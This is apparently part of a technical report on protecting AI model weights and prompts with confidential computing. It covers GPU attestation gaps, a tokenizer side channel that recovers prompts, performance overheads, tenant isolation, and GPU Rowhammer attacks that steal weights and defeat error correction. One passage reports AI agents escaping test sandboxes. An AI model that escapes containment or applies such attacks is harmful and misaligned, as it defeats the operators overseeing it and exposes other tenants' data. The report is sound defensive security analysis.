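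False alarms like these put pressure on the lab to relax its policy. A strict broker would have kept lripoll96's service offline after every reboot, and an engineer could fix that in a minute by adding c80a9b62 to the list of accepted values. NVIDIA's remote service has a policy step for known mismatches like this. But an exception is safe only if the lab understands what the record measures, and lripoll96 had to ask NVIDIA what record 9 was. If the lab accepts a value it can't explain, it also accepts whatever else might produce that value. Restarting the machine and keeping spare GPUs costs more but avoids the problem.

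The broker also needs a rule for missing values. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists separate fields in the result for whether secure boot is on and whether the GPU's debugging facilities are enabled. Both fields were blank in lripoll96's output because of another known bug. A broker that rejects a GPU only when debugging is "enabled" would accept the blank. For valuable weights, requiring "disabled" is better, even though it would shut out healthy chips until NVIDIA fixed the bug.

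### What a pass proves

A pass is good evidence that the lab is dealing with a real NVIDIA GPU, started in confidential mode with firmware and settings NVIDIA approved. A host can't get a pass by imitating a GPU in software or by loading modified firmware.

The GPU's report does not cover the driver program, although some of its measurements are labelled "driver". In the forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user reported loading a modified NVIDIA driver and still passing attestation. A reply explained that these measurements refer to firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, and that NVIDIA's attestation doesn't check the driver program. This is a serious gap for anyone who checks only the GPU, because the driver negotiates the secret from which all 44 keys are derived, and a malicious driver could give those keys to the host.

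The lab has to use the CPU's evidence to fill this gap. Google Cloud advises customers to turn on Secure Boot, which allows only drivers signed by the operating system's maker to load. The lab can go further by building the virtual machine's disk image itself and checking that the CPU's measurements match it. Intel offers a workflow that collects evidence from both the virtual machine and the GPU and sends each to a separate verifier.

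The strength of the CPU's evidence also depends on what signs it. Google Cloud offers reports signed by AMD's or Intel's hardware, and reports from a virtual security chip that Google runs in software. The virtual chip's reports cover the boot loader and kernel, which is useful against an intruder. They offer less protection against Google itself, because Google manages the component that signs them.

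The GPU's report also doesn't identify the model. The virtual machine attests the GPU before loading the weights, so the report would be the same for a carefully tested model and one with a backdoor. A developer who wants to prove which model is running needs trusted software in the virtual machine to hash the weights as they load. With TDX, the virtual machine can add this hash to a measurement register that the CPU includes in its signed report. The developer has to build this step, which connects chip attestation to a claim about AI safety.

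Even a complete set of measurements only identifies software, so the hospital still has to read the lab's serving code or rely on someone who has.

Customers also have to trust NVIDIA, which makes the chip, certifies its identity, signs the firmware and publishes the values that count as correct. If NVIDIA signed firmware with a backdoor, by choice or under a government order, or if someone else signed it with a stolen NVIDIA key, a GPU running that firmware would pass every check. Much of the firmware is closed source, so outsiders can't build it themselves and compare the hashes. A hospital may reasonably accept this risk, but it is harder to accept for a government that wants to use American chips to verify another country's promises.

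Finally, passing attestation only provides evidence about the system at that moment. NVIDIA says attestation typically happens once, at start-up, but the service may then run for weeks. If an intruder breaks into the virtual machine on the third day, the report from the first day remains valid. Requesting new reports at intervals would reveal a newly revoked certificate or a GPU that had restarted with different settings. The lab could then stop sending prompts and new versions of the model, but it couldn't take back a key it had already released. The evidence is also reliable only if nobody has physically tampered with the server, because an attacker with access to its memory modules can forge the CPU's part of it.

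### The links between GPUs

When a model is too large for one GPU, the lab has to check the links between GPUs as well. On an eight-GPU Hopper server, the cloud company assigns all eight GPUs and their four switches to one confidential virtual machine. Attestation then measures the configuration of the GPUs and the switches. The links are unencrypted, so this mode is safe only if no other customer shares them.

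Blackwell's B300 servers are more flexible because the cloud company can divide the eight GPUs into groups of one, two or four and rent each group to a different customer. All the groups share the same switches. A program on the host, the Fabric Manager, activates the groups and sets the routes through the switches before each customer's virtual machine boots.

Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, tested this arrangement for Phala, a company that builds confidential cloud services. A customer could verify the CPU's evidence, each GPU's report, confidential mode, and the state of the links as seen from inside the virtual machine. But the host, which the customer distrusts, still controlled the Fabric Manager, and the customer could not check which version had run, how the cloud company had configured it, or what routes it had programmed into the switches.

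If link encryption works, the consequences are probably limited, because a host that misdirected the traffic should obtain only ciphertext. It could still learn the size and timing of messages, or cut the connection. When Yin and Wang ran two customers with two GPUs each at the same time, each virtual machine saw only its own pair. The host was cooperating, so the test shows that the separation works in normal use but not whether it would survive an attack. Yin and Wang also ran into errors caused by outdated group settings in the Fabric Manager.

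Yin and Wang suggest running the Fabric Manager in its own attested virtual machine and having it sign the routes. NVIDIA already provides signed firmware measurements for the switches in some of its systems, but these would not be enough, because a firmware hash doesn't reveal routes that the host programs afterwards.

In the meantime, the lab could rent all eight GPUs so that no other customer should be on the links between them, though the host would still control the routes. A model small enough to fit on one GPU can avoid the problem. The 115-gigabyte model that Asad and Grunseid tested would fit on a B300, which has 288 gigabytes of memory.

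### Designs that trust less of the server

NVIDIA's approach inherits any flaws in the CPU's protections. *ASCEND-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024) compares several designs that divide trust differently and presents one from Huawei and ETH Zurich.

The early academic designs also relied on the CPU. Graviton kept a root of trust in the GPU and let remote customers verify it, but used an Intel SGX enclave on the host to control the GPU. HIX needed changes to the CPU and offered only local attestation, in which one program on a machine checks another, so it would not help a lab that rents a remote server. A later design for Graphcore's AI processors removed the host from the trusted computing base, but required extensive changes to the hardware and a special compiler that turned each model into an encrypted program in advance.

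In ASCEND-CC, Dhar and colleagues removed the need to trust the host by changing only the firmware and software of a Huawei Ascend 910A. The lab and the hospital each send encrypted data to the accelerator, which has its own root of trust. The accelerator cuts off the host's access to the memory it is about to use before decrypting the model and the data. It encrypts the results before restoring access.

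Even when its memory access is blocked, the untrusted host still sends the list of tasks the accelerator will carry out. A malicious host could add a task that copies the weights to its own memory. ASCEND-CC therefore checks the tasks and the programs they call before the model runs. NVIDIA's design relies on the virtual machine to do this, which is another reason the lab has to verify the driver.

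| Design | What must be trusted on the host | What the customer can verify | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graviton (2018) | An SGX enclave | The GPU, remotely | Emulation |
| HIX (2019) | A modified CPU and its enclaves | Only checks made on the same machine | Research design |
| Graphcore (2023) | Nothing | The accelerator, remotely | Research design with new hardware |
| NVIDIA H100 | The CPU and the confidential virtual machine | The GPU remotely, and the CPU separately | Commercial product |
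| ASCEND-CC (2024) | Nothing | The accelerator and its list of tasks, remotely | Modified firmware on a commercial chip |

ASCEND-CC's extra protection slowed a model with 125 million parameters by 0.91% and one with 8 billion by 0.028%, with inputs of about 2,000 tokens. Both models were small and ran on a single accelerator with 32 gigabytes of memory, so the experiment is weak evidence about the slowdown for a frontier model spread over many chips. Dhar and colleagues also excluded side channels from their threat model. Their prototype shows that Huawei's hardware could support confidential computing, but does not establish whether Huawei sells that feature.

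Google Cloud's attestation guide explains how to verify confidential virtual machines and NVIDIA GPUs, but not Google's own TPUs. This is consistent with elsiejang1's report that TPUs did not yet support confidential computing in late 2025. A lab that puts its weights on TPUs therefore relies more heavily on Google's internal controls.

The key service run by AWS, Amazon's cloud division, can withhold a key until a Nitro Enclave, an isolated environment for CPU programs, provides the right measurements. This automates key release well, but the measurements identify the enclave's software, not an accelerator. AWS's own virtualisation system also produces them, so the check is more useful against intruders and careless staff than against AWS itself.

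AMD's server CPUs supply half of the evidence for a confidential NVIDIA GPU. Honeycomb (2023), an academic system for GPUs programmed through AMD's own interface, inspected each program before it ran. It relied on AMD's CPU protections and had no root of trust in the GPU. AMD's newer SEV-TIO technology is meant to let a confidential virtual machine verify a device and then give it direct access to private memory. It uses industry-standard protocols, so other accelerator makers could support it.

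## Protecting weights and prompts while the chip computes

Once the key broker releases the key, the lab's virtual machine decrypts the weights and must then move them into the GPU. The hospital's prompts take the same route. As with a disk, the data pass through a staging buffer (NVIDIA calls it a bounce buffer) that the untrusted host can also read.

A prompt crosses in four steps:

1. Software in the virtual machine encrypts the prompt with AES-GCM, a standard cipher that also attaches an authentication tag, a short code that exposes any later change.
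2. It writes the ciphertext into the staging buffer.
3. One of the GPU's copy engines fetches the ciphertext over PCIe.
4. The copy engine checks the tag and decrypts the prompt into the compute protected region, the part of GPU memory behind the firewall.

The copy engine encrypts answers, and the virtual machine decrypts them. The host can copy the contents of the staging buffer, but it gets only ciphertext, and if it changes a byte, the tag no longer matches. The host might also resend an old message so that the model processes an earlier prompt again. Gu and colleagues explain that each channel prevents this with a counter that changes the encryption of every message, so a repeated message fails the tag check.

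Once the GPU's computing cores have used the protected region, any attempt they make to access memory outside it causes a fault, so a buggy or malicious GPU program can't simply write the weights to shared memory in plaintext.

### Whether the GPU's memory is encrypted

Whether a Blackwell GPU encrypts traffic to its memory seems to depend on the card. NVIDIA (2025) writes in its software release notes that the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition encrypts traffic between the GPU and its external memory chips, but for the B200 it mentions only encrypted transfers through the staging buffer. The difference makes physical sense because the RTX PRO 6000 uses separate memory chips, whose connections someone could probe on the circuit board, while the B200 and B300 have their memory in the same package as the processor.

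Yin and Wang write that memory on the B300 is protected by a firewall but not encrypted, but they rely on Gu and colleagues, who studied the older H100. Their own speed tests don't show whether the B300 encrypts its memory. In confidential mode, matrix multiplication ran at 0.998 of its normal speed and a memory test at 0.912, but a fast hardware cipher might produce similar figures. Until NVIDIA documents memory encryption for the B200 and B300, a lab should assume that its weights are in plaintext in these chips' memory, protected only by the firewall and the sealed package.

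NVIDIA left the links between GPUs unencrypted on Hopper to keep them fast. For encrypted links such as Blackwell's, Gu and colleagues expect each pair of GPUs to share its own keys. The sender would place ciphertext in a small unprotected part of its memory, and the receiver would copy and decrypt it. They describe this as a design requirement but did not observe it, because their test machine couldn't run several GPUs in confidential mode.

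### Six paths and what leaks from them

The prompt takes one of several routes between the virtual machine and the GPU. Gu and colleagues used modified drivers to identify six routes on the H100, and dumped the shared memory as a hostile host would.

| Path | What it carries | What the host can see or change |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GPU System Processor | Management requests and replies | Unencrypted headers; the host might reorder, repeat or drop commands |
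| Memory transfers through that processor | Small blocks of driver data | Timing that hints at the size of a transfer |
| Memory faults | Reports of invalid memory accesses | A pointer that moves whenever a fault occurs |
| Unified virtual memory | Instructions for moving pages between CPU and GPU memory | Unencrypted queue data on the channel that sets up the others |
| Memory scrubbing | Orders to wipe freed memory | The orders themselves; the host might alter the signal that wiping is complete |
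| CUDA, NVIDIA's system for running programs on GPUs | Weights, prompts, GPU programs and their settings | Unknown, because the software is closed source |

The driver encrypts the content of each command but leaves its header in plaintext. An attacker can easily find these headers in the machine's memory because the driver keeps a table of their addresses, and the first entry in the table is the table's own address. A program can locate the table by checking whether each 4,096-byte page starts with its own address. It can then follow each command, and when a command fills more than one slot in the queue, it can identify the command's type with high accuracy from the number of slots.

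To look for timing leaks, Gu and colleagues recorded all 4,394 transfers through the GPU System Processor during the life of one virtual machine. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes took about the same time, but those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer. A host that times the requests could therefore tell large transfers from small ones.

None of this exposed a weight or a prompt, but the leaks show what the GPU is doing and when. The possible interference with commands is more worrying, though Gu and colleagues did not build an attack from it. For example, the host could use the virtual-memory path to point the GPU at false instructions, but the GPU should reject them because they lack a valid signature. Gu and colleagues reported their findings to NVIDIA, and they recommend encrypting the headers and making transfers take constant time.

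The CUDA path matters most to the lab and the hospital, but it is the one Gu and colleagues could examine least. They saw NVIDIA's software fetch encryption keys for it, but had to infer the rest. Asad and Grunseid supply some of the missing evidence. While copying 8.25 gibibytes from a B200 GPU to the virtual machine, they counted 17,505 calls to the decryption software, which together handled 8.44 gibibytes. This is good evidence that NVIDIA encrypts bulk data on the way, but it doesn't show whether smaller items, such as the settings of each GPU program, are also encrypted.

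### Reading prompts from an encrypted virtual machine

A more serious leak occurs on the CPU, before the prompt reaches the GPU. Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues showed in *TDXRay* (2026) that a malicious host can reconstruct prompts from a virtual machine protected by Intel's TDX without decrypting any of its memory.

The attack exploits tokenization, in which the serving software looks up pieces of the prompt in a large table to find their numbers. A given piece, such as "Hello", is always in the same place in the table, so an attacker who can see which places the software visits, in order, can work out the text. The attacker needs the model's vocabulary but not its weights, and the vocabulary is public for most models that derive from open ones.

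TDX hides the contents of a virtual machine's memory from the host but still lets the host allocate that memory. The host can temporarily block the pages that hold the table. When the virtual machine tries to access one, the processor interrupts it and reports the page to the host. The host unblocks the page, lets the virtual machine continue, and then checks the processor's cache, a small, fast memory they share, to find which 64-byte line the virtual machine accessed. This narrows the lookup to one or two entries in the table.

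The attacker first has to find the table. In Meta's Llama 3.2, the table's 128,256 entries were spread over 2,175 pages, and Hornetz and colleagues located them by sending the model about 4,000 of their own prompts over six hours. The entries stay in the same positions until the program restarts.

They tested the attack on 500 one-sentence questions, which the victim processed once each, and used another language model to clean up the results.

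| | Llama 3.2 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity to the real prompt | 91.5% | 94.2% |
| Prompts recovered perfectly, of 500 | 287 | 316 |
| Complete credit card details recovered from fictitious profiles | 79.2% | 93.6% |
| US Social Security numbers recovered from the same profiles | 90.8% | 99.8% |

Such a leak would defeat the hospital's purpose in renting a confidential machine. The lab would lose less, because the attack doesn't reveal the weights.

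The experiment was easier than an attack on a commercial service would be. The virtual machine had one processor core, ran a small model entirely on the CPU, and handled one prompt at a time. A busy server tokenizes many users' prompts at once on many cores, which should make the traces harder to separate. But moving the model to a GPU would not protect the prompts, since tokenization normally stays on the CPU. The servers in both Blackwell performance studies below use TDX.

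Hornetz and colleagues informed Intel and several companies that offer private AI, including Apple, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, of the leak in November 2025. Intel responded, in a notice also called *TDXRay* (2026), that developers can prevent it in software by following Intel's guidance on side channels. AMD, in its own *TDXRay* notice, classes the techniques as known and outside the scope of its protections. Both companies leave prevention to the developers of the serving software, who may never have thought of a tokenizer as a security risk.

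The best available fix is a data-oblivious table, whose memory access patterns are indistinguishable whatever the software looks up. Hornetz and colleagues found one 52 to 369 times slower than an ordinary table, but a lookup still took only microseconds, and for short prompts running the model takes far longer. *OTRO* (2026) explores the same kind of defence with another form of oblivious memory. An operator can also watch from inside the virtual machine for the unusual number of page faults that the attack causes.

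### Why estimates of the cost range from 1% to 40%

Encryption slows data transfers to the GPU. On a B300, Yin and Wang measured transfers from the virtual machine to the GPU at 55 gigabytes per second with confidential mode off and 11 with it on. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 on a B200. Using more processor threads did not help, because each GPU's encrypted session runs on a single core.

A slow link has little effect on a service that rarely uses it. At 10 gigabytes per second, the 115-gigabyte model that Asad and Grunseid tested would take about 12 seconds to load, and the service loads it only once. A prompt is only a few kilobytes, but some services still slow down by a third.

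| Test | Software | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid: 229-billion-parameter model on four or eight B200s | Tuned SGLang | 1.5–3% |
| Asad and Grunseid: 8-billion-parameter model on one B200 | Standard SGLang | 34–39% |
| Yin and Wang: four models of 26 to 35 billion parameters on one B300 | Standard vLLM | About 13–27% |
| Yin and Wang: 120-billion-parameter model with a limited rate of requests | vLLM | 1.1% |
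| NVIDIA: 397-billion-parameter model on B300s | Patched SGLang | 1–7.5% |

The large slowdowns in SGLang and vLLM, two widely used programs for serving language models, come from how they coordinate the CPU with the GPU. In confidential mode, a GPU still does arithmetic at nearly full speed, but it exchanges many small messages with the CPU to produce each token. Confidential mode adds a delay to each message that barely depends on the message's length.

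Asad and Grunseid isolated part of this overhead with a small program that imitates one decode step, which produces the next token for each conversation in a batch of eight. A step consists of about 181 kernels, which are short GPU programs. The CPU normally launches each kernel separately, but it can also record the whole sequence in advance as a CUDA graph and start it with a single command.

| Microseconds per step | Confidential mode off | Confidential mode on | Added |
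|---|---|---|---|
| 181 separate launches | 2,644 | 6,358 | 3,714 |
| One graph | 2,500 | 2,589 | 89 |

Confidential mode makes the step take 2.4 times as long with separate launches but only 3.6% longer with the graph, although the GPU does the same calculations either way.

Dividing 3,714 microseconds by 181 launches gives about 20.5 microseconds per launch. But when Asad and Grunseid timed launches in isolation, confidential mode added only about 12 microseconds each, which would explain about 2,200 of the 3,714. They don't reconcile the two figures. They call 12 microseconds a floor, and they measured about 31 microseconds per launch on a machine with eight GPUs in confidential mode, but the imitation step ran on one GPU. Copying the chosen token back to the CPU doesn't account for the gap either, since it took about 5 microseconds in a smaller version of the test.

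The lower figure, 12 microseconds per launch, fits a real server better. When Asad and Grunseid ran a 9-billion-parameter model in vLLM, confidential mode lengthened each step from 4.51 to 6.79 milliseconds. At 12 microseconds each, 190 launches would account for the extra 2.28 milliseconds, and vLLM makes about 185 because it splits its graph at every layer of the model. At 20.5 microseconds each, those 185 launches would have added 3.8 milliseconds. The time added per launch evidently varies with the setting, so neither figure is a reliable basis for predicting the slowdown on another server. The benefit of making fewer launches is much better established.

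Yin and Wang explained the vLLM slowdown differently. They profiled a 27-billion-parameter model serving 128 requests at once and found that certain small copies to the GPU, which normally took 32 microseconds, took 1,389 in confidential mode. There were 1,138 of these copies, and they accounted for almost all of the lost time. Yin and Wang ruled out launches as the cause in their tests because running without graphs slowed the server equally in both modes.

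Combining or rearranging the copies barely helped, but changing the schedule did. By default, vLLM prepares the next step while the results of the last one are still being transferred back. This saves time on an ordinary GPU, which can handle several transfers at once. In confidential mode, transfers run one at a time, so overlapping them adds work without saving time.

| Tokens per second | Confidential mode off | Confidential mode on |
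|---|---|---|
| Overlapping steps (default) | 4,522 | 3,550 |
| One step after another | 4,153 | 4,104 |

Turning the overlap off recovers 57% of the loss. The two figures in the bottom row put the remaining loss from confidential mode at about 1%, but the loss is still 9% relative to the fastest ordinary configuration. Both percentages are correct, though a seller will naturally prefer to quote the first. A small patch that moves the waiting to a separate thread reduced the gap with the fastest ordinary configuration to about 8% at 512 simultaneous requests, but Yin and Wang had to return the machine before they could repeat that test.

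The two studies are therefore compatible on the total overhead. Asad and Grunseid's 1–3% is for software adapted to confidential mode, and they report even higher overhead for standard software than Yin and Wang do. Asad and Grunseid found the same lost overlap in SGLang, and a patch reduced the loss on one GPU to under 1% in most tests. The studies still disagree about what slows vLLM. Yin and Wang timed the individual calls, which is stronger evidence than a division that gives roughly the right number, but the two teams used different models and loads. NVIDIA lists both causes and considers launches the larger one in many cases.

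Faster GPUs make the problem relatively worse because they shorten everything except the messages. The same software and workload lost about 10% on an RTX PRO 6000 and 26% on a B300. The lasting solution is trusted I/O, which gives the GPU direct access to private memory while hardware encrypts the PCIe link. AMD's SEV-TIO is meant to allow this. Nertney and Mandakolathur note that the CPU, the GPU and any switch between them must all support it. According to Gu and colleagues, Hopper and Blackwell still used staging buffers as of NVIDIA's driver version 590. Linux gained its first support for trusted I/O in February 2026. Trusted I/O would also remove the shared memory where Gu and colleagues found most of their leaks, but it would not address the tokenizer.

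### Models that need several GPUs

Encrypted NVLink slows communication between GPUs, and better scheduling can't remove the slowdown. Asad and Grunseid found that encryption reduced the bandwidth between B200s by 11–18% and raised the delay for a small message from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds.

This matters more when the GPUs need one another's results often. In tensor parallelism, each layer of the model is split across several GPUs, which must combine their partial results before starting the next layer. While the model reads a prompt, they exchange results for all of its tokens at once. While it writes, they exchange results for one token per conversation at a time, and most of the delay overlaps with other work. With prompts of 1,024 tokens, the overhead of confidential mode was 14.4% when answers were 256 tokens long and 1.1% when they were 2,048.

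This is a problem for some safety tools. A misuse detector that reads a long conversation and returns a one-word verdict spends almost all its computation on reading, so it would incur the higher overhead unless it fit on one GPU.

Splitting a model across fewer GPUs also helps. The 229-billion-parameter model lost about 3% across eight GPUs but 1.5% across four, and four GPUs still ran at 94% of the speed of eight. Operators can also divide the work in other ways, such as placing different parts of a mixture-of-experts model (which uses only some of its parts for each token) on different GPUs. With prompts of 32,000 tokens, a model arranged this way lost 1.9%, while another model that used tensor parallelism lost 14.5%.

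Training requires constant data exchanges, so confidential mode slows it down more. On eight B200s, training was 10–13% slower, except that a 41-billion-parameter model took 24% longer per step with FP8, an 8-bit number format that developers use to speed up training. A lab that trains in FP8 and wants to protect its model from the first day should therefore plan for a slowdown of more than 10–13%.

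Neither study covers the largest models, which need many servers. NVIDIA's confidential mode doesn't support GPUDirect RDMA, the usual way for GPUs in different servers to exchange data directly, so the data has to go through each server's CPU and its slow encrypted link. Asad and Grunseid expect this to complicate large services but didn't measure the effect. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* page advertises near-native speed for the company's 72-GPU Rubin racks but gives no test results.

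### How far to trust the figures

Confidential.ai and Phala, the firms behind the two studies, sell confidential computing, and NVIDIA sells the chips. All three benefit if customers believe that the protection reduces performance only slightly, and the two smaller firms also benefit if customers believe that limiting the loss takes expertise. There are still reasons to take the measurements seriously. Both studies report large performance losses as well as small ones, and their results are consistent with each other and with NVIDIA's statement that arithmetic on the GPU is almost unaffected.

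Asad and Grunseid ran their main test five times per mode in two separate sessions, but ran most other tests once, with an error of about two percentage points. Most of Yin and Wang's B300 figures come from single runs, so the 44-fold slowdown they measured for small copies is more reliable than a difference of 1%.

All three compare one virtual machine with another, so they leave out the overhead of the virtual machine itself, which a lab that now runs its models directly on the hardware would also incur. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), which measured the overhead of several protected environments, found that choices in setting up a virtual machine, such as which physical cores it uses, can affect speed more than switching on TDX.

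### What an operator should check

To protect secrecy, the operator should run the GPU in full confidential mode, because in developer mode it accepts work before anyone has verified it. Checking the attestation result reveals which mode is in use. The tokenizer should use a data-oblivious table if the threat model includes the host. The operator also needs a plan for replacing encryption keys. In August 2025, NVIDIA did not support changing keys during operation on single Blackwell GPUs or eight-GPU Hopper servers. It warned that the eight-GPU servers could get new keys only by restarting the virtual machine, and that a service that ran long enough to exhaust its message counters would crash.

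The other settings affect speed, and the default is often wrong.

| Setting | What to choose | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA graphs | Record as much of each step as possible | Cut the added time in the imitation step from 3,714 to 89 microseconds |
| Scheduling in SGLang | A version that copies results back on a separate thread | Without it, one GPU lost 34–39% |
| Scheduling in vLLM | Test with overlapping steps turned off | Recovered 57% of the loss on a B300 |
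| Automatic tuning | A version that reads the GPU's global clock | Confidential mode disables the usual timers, so the tuner may pick slow kernels |
| Encryption library | OpenSSL 3.5.0 or newer | NVIDIA says it encrypts staging-buffer traffic faster |
| KV cache | Keep it on the GPU; move out only the parts that users return to | This cut the wait for a first token from 1,615 to 544 milliseconds on an RTX PRO 6000 |
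| Loading of weights | Several parallel connections to the GPU, opened in advance | Cut the loading time of a 120-billion-parameter model from 287 to 8.4 seconds |
| Number of GPUs per layer | No more than the model needs | Halved the loss for the 229-billion-parameter model |
| Speed tests | The operator's own prompts, with the mode on and off, restarting the machine between runs | Asad and Grunseid once measured a 16% loss that was really 2%, because of leftovers from an earlier run |

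## Keeping customers apart on shared accelerators

Confidential mode protects the lab's weights from the cloud company's host, but the cloud company may also rent parts of the same accelerator to other customers. A small model leaves much of a modern GPU idle, so several customers can share one and split its cost. Any of these customers, called tenants, could be an attacker, and renting time gives them access to the machine without a stolen password.

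### Four ways to divide the hardware

The cheapest arrangement puts each tenant's program in a container, a package that holds the program and its files but relies on the host's kernel. The programs take turns on the whole GPU or run side by side through NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS). *Flex-MIG* (2025) reports that programs under MPS share the GPU's memory and L2 cache, so they can interfere with one another. Their data stay apart mainly because of page tables, which translate the addresses a program uses into physical memory locations. A program normally can't reach a location that its tables don't list.

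NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides a chip into partitions, each with its own computing cores, memory and share of the L2 cache. An A100 with 40 gigabytes of memory can hold up to seven. *GPU-Virt-Bench* (2025), which compares ways of sharing GPUs, treats MIG as the practical upper limit of isolation in NVIDIA's current technology. But partitions come in only a few fixed sizes, and the operator has to stop the work on the card to change them. Free capacity can also end up in pieces that don't fit any waiting job. *An Online Fragmentation-Aware Scheduler for Managing GPU-Sharing Workloads on Multi-Instance GPUs* (2025) presents a scheduler meant to reduce this problem. MIG doesn't help with large models, which need a whole GPU or several.

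A tenant can instead rent a whole GPU, attached to its own virtual machine. The tenant then shares none of the GPU's memory or cores and runs its own copy of the driver, but it also pays for any capacity it leaves idle. If its model would fit in the smallest partition, which has about one-seventh of the GPU's computing power, the other six-sevenths goes unused.

A model that needs several GPUs can run on one of the B300's groups. Yin and Wang found 15 groups on their eight-GPU machine: one of eight GPUs, two of four, four of two and eight of one. A customer who needs five GPUs therefore has to rent eight. Activating a group takes 10 to 20 seconds. Inside a group of two, the GPUs exchanged data at 510 gigabytes per second, about 45 times as fast as one program could send data from the virtual machine to a GPU. With the direct links switched off, the rate between GPUs fell to about 10 megabytes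 per second, so separating the GPUs completely isn't realistic for a large model.

| Arrangement | What tenants still share | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Containers on one GPU | Host kernel, driver, GPU memory, caches and cores | Weak separation |
| MIG partitions | Some circuits on the GPU; the driver too, if tenants use containers | Fixed sizes, and too small for large models |
| A whole GPU in a virtual machine | The rest of the server, including the hypervisor | Idle capacity |
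| A B300 group of two or four | The rest of the server and the switches between GPUs | Few sizes, and switch routes that the tenant can't verify |
| All eight GPUs | Nothing on the GPU side | The price of the whole machine |

Shared links may leak information even when nobody can read the data on them. *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) cites an earlier experiment that used congestion on NVLink to infer how GPUs were communicating. The method required saturating the link, which is harder on newer, faster hardware. Yin and Wang did not look for such leaks when they ran two customers side by side on a B300 server.

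### Getting out of a container

In a container escape, a program breaks out of its container and takes control of the host, which also gives it access to the other tenants' containers. It can escape through the shared kernel or through the software that connects containers to the GPU, because that software runs on the host with high privileges. In September 2024 and July 2025, the cloud-security company Wiz disclosed serious flaws in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, which is software of this kind, that could let a malicious container take over the host.

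NVIDIA has patched both flaws, but operators have to install the patches. These patches won't protect against future flaws, so giving each tenant a separate virtual machine, as NVIDIA's confidential design does, is the more durable defence.

The program that escapes may belong to an AI agent rather than a human attacker. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment in July and that the Kimi K3 model broke out of its sandbox at the UK AI Security Institute in August 2026. Neither escape required a hardware flaw. An operator who lets agents write and run their own GPU programs should therefore treat them as untrusted tenants, even on a card that no other customer uses.

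### Flipping bits in a neighbour's memory

A tenant can also attack the memory itself. Memory chips store each bit as an electric charge in a small cell and arrange the cells in rows. The charge leaks away, so the chip has to refresh every row, at least once every 32 milliseconds in the GDDR6 memory of many workstation cards. Opening a row slightly disturbs the rows beside it. In a Rowhammer attack, a program opens a row so many times between refreshes that bits in neighbouring rows flip. Page tables don't prevent this, because the program only accesses memory that it is allowed to use.

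Memory makers added a defence called Target Row Refresh, which looks for heavily used rows and refreshes their neighbours early. But it can track only a limited number of rows, so attackers hide the rows used in the attack among many decoys.

In *GPUHammer* (2025), University of Toronto researchers demonstrated Rowhammer, already a familiar threat to ordinary processors, on a GPU. They found eight bit flips across four memory banks on an RTX A6000 workstation card. TechRadar's *Nvidia warns users some GPUs could be at risk of damaging cyberattack* reports that a single flip cut a model's accuracy from 80% to 1%.

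Flipping one bit can do this much damage because, in a common 16-bit format, five of the bits set the number's scale. Flipping the highest of those five turns a weight of 0.5 into 32,768, which can overwhelm the rest of the calculation.

After showing that bit flips could damage data, the Toronto group used them to steal it. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) flipped a bit in one of the attacker's own page tables, which NVIDIA GPUs keep in ordinary GPU memory. The altered entry pointed to another page table, so the attacker could write entries there and reach any location in GPU memory. The researchers used this access to extract secret keys from NVIDIA's post-quantum cryptography library and copy a language model's weights.

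The attack also gave root access (full administrative control) on the host. An input-output memory management unit (IOMMU) is meant to stop a device from accessing host memory it isn't authorized to use. The attack bypassed it by corrupting data that the GPU was allowed to write and that the host's driver trusted.

Earlier GPU attacks opened the decoy rows about as often as the rows that did the damage. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) worked out when Target Row Refresh acts and concentrated on the damaging rows, opening them 6.6 times as intensively as the earlier attacks had. The number of bit flips rose by a much larger factor.

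| Attack | Flips per gigabyte, error correction off | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer (2025) | 16 | Ruined a model's accuracy |
| GeForge (2026) | 18 | Root access to the host, with the IOMMU off |
| GPUBreach (2026) | 45 | Stole keys and weights; root access with the IOMMU on |
| GDDRHammer (2026) | 758 | Root access to the host, with the IOMMU off |
| GPUThor (2026) | 72,768 to 377,552, depending on the card | Root access with error correction on |

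All the figures were measured on the A6000 except GPUThor's range, which covers four workstation cards. On the A6000, GPUThor produced 114,488 bit flips per gigabyte. With error correction off, the whole attack on that card took 1.1 minutes, including the search for a usable flip, compared with 21.9 hours using GPUHammer's method.

### How three flips defeat error correction

After GPUHammer, NVIDIA advised users to turn on error-correcting code (ECC), as TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* reported. ECC stores extra check bits with the data so the GPU can find and repair errors. On cards with GDDR6 memory, it reduces speed by up to 10% and uses about 6% of the memory. The GPUBreach researchers found two cloud companies that rented out such cards with ECC off by default.

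Lin and colleagues infer from the pattern of errors that NVIDIA's error-correcting code protects words of 16 bytes, each of which could hold eight 16-bit weights. In the usual design, any two valid combinations of data and check bits differ in at least four bits, which determines how many flipped bits the hardware can correct or detect.

| Flips in one word | Where the damaged word lies | What the hardware does |
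|---|---|---|
| One | One flip from the original, and at least three from any other valid word | Restores the original |
| Two | Two flips from the original, and perhaps two from another valid word | Reports an error it cannot repair |
| Three | Three flips from the original, but perhaps only one from another valid word | May flip a fourth bit and accept the wrong word |

(NVIDIA hasn't published its code, and the real scheme must differ a little. Lin and colleagues infer eight check bits per word, but a code that catches every double error in 16 bytes needs nine.)

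ECC stopped the earlier attacks because two flips almost never landed in the same word. A memory bank on the A6000 has about 8.4 million words. GPUHammer produced two flips per bank, and two flips placed at random would share a word about once in 8.4 million tries. GPUThor produced 14,311 flips per bank, and random placement would give about 12 pairs that share a word. Lin and colleagues counted 13 on average. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of flips, so ECC failed quickly once an attack could produce many more flips.

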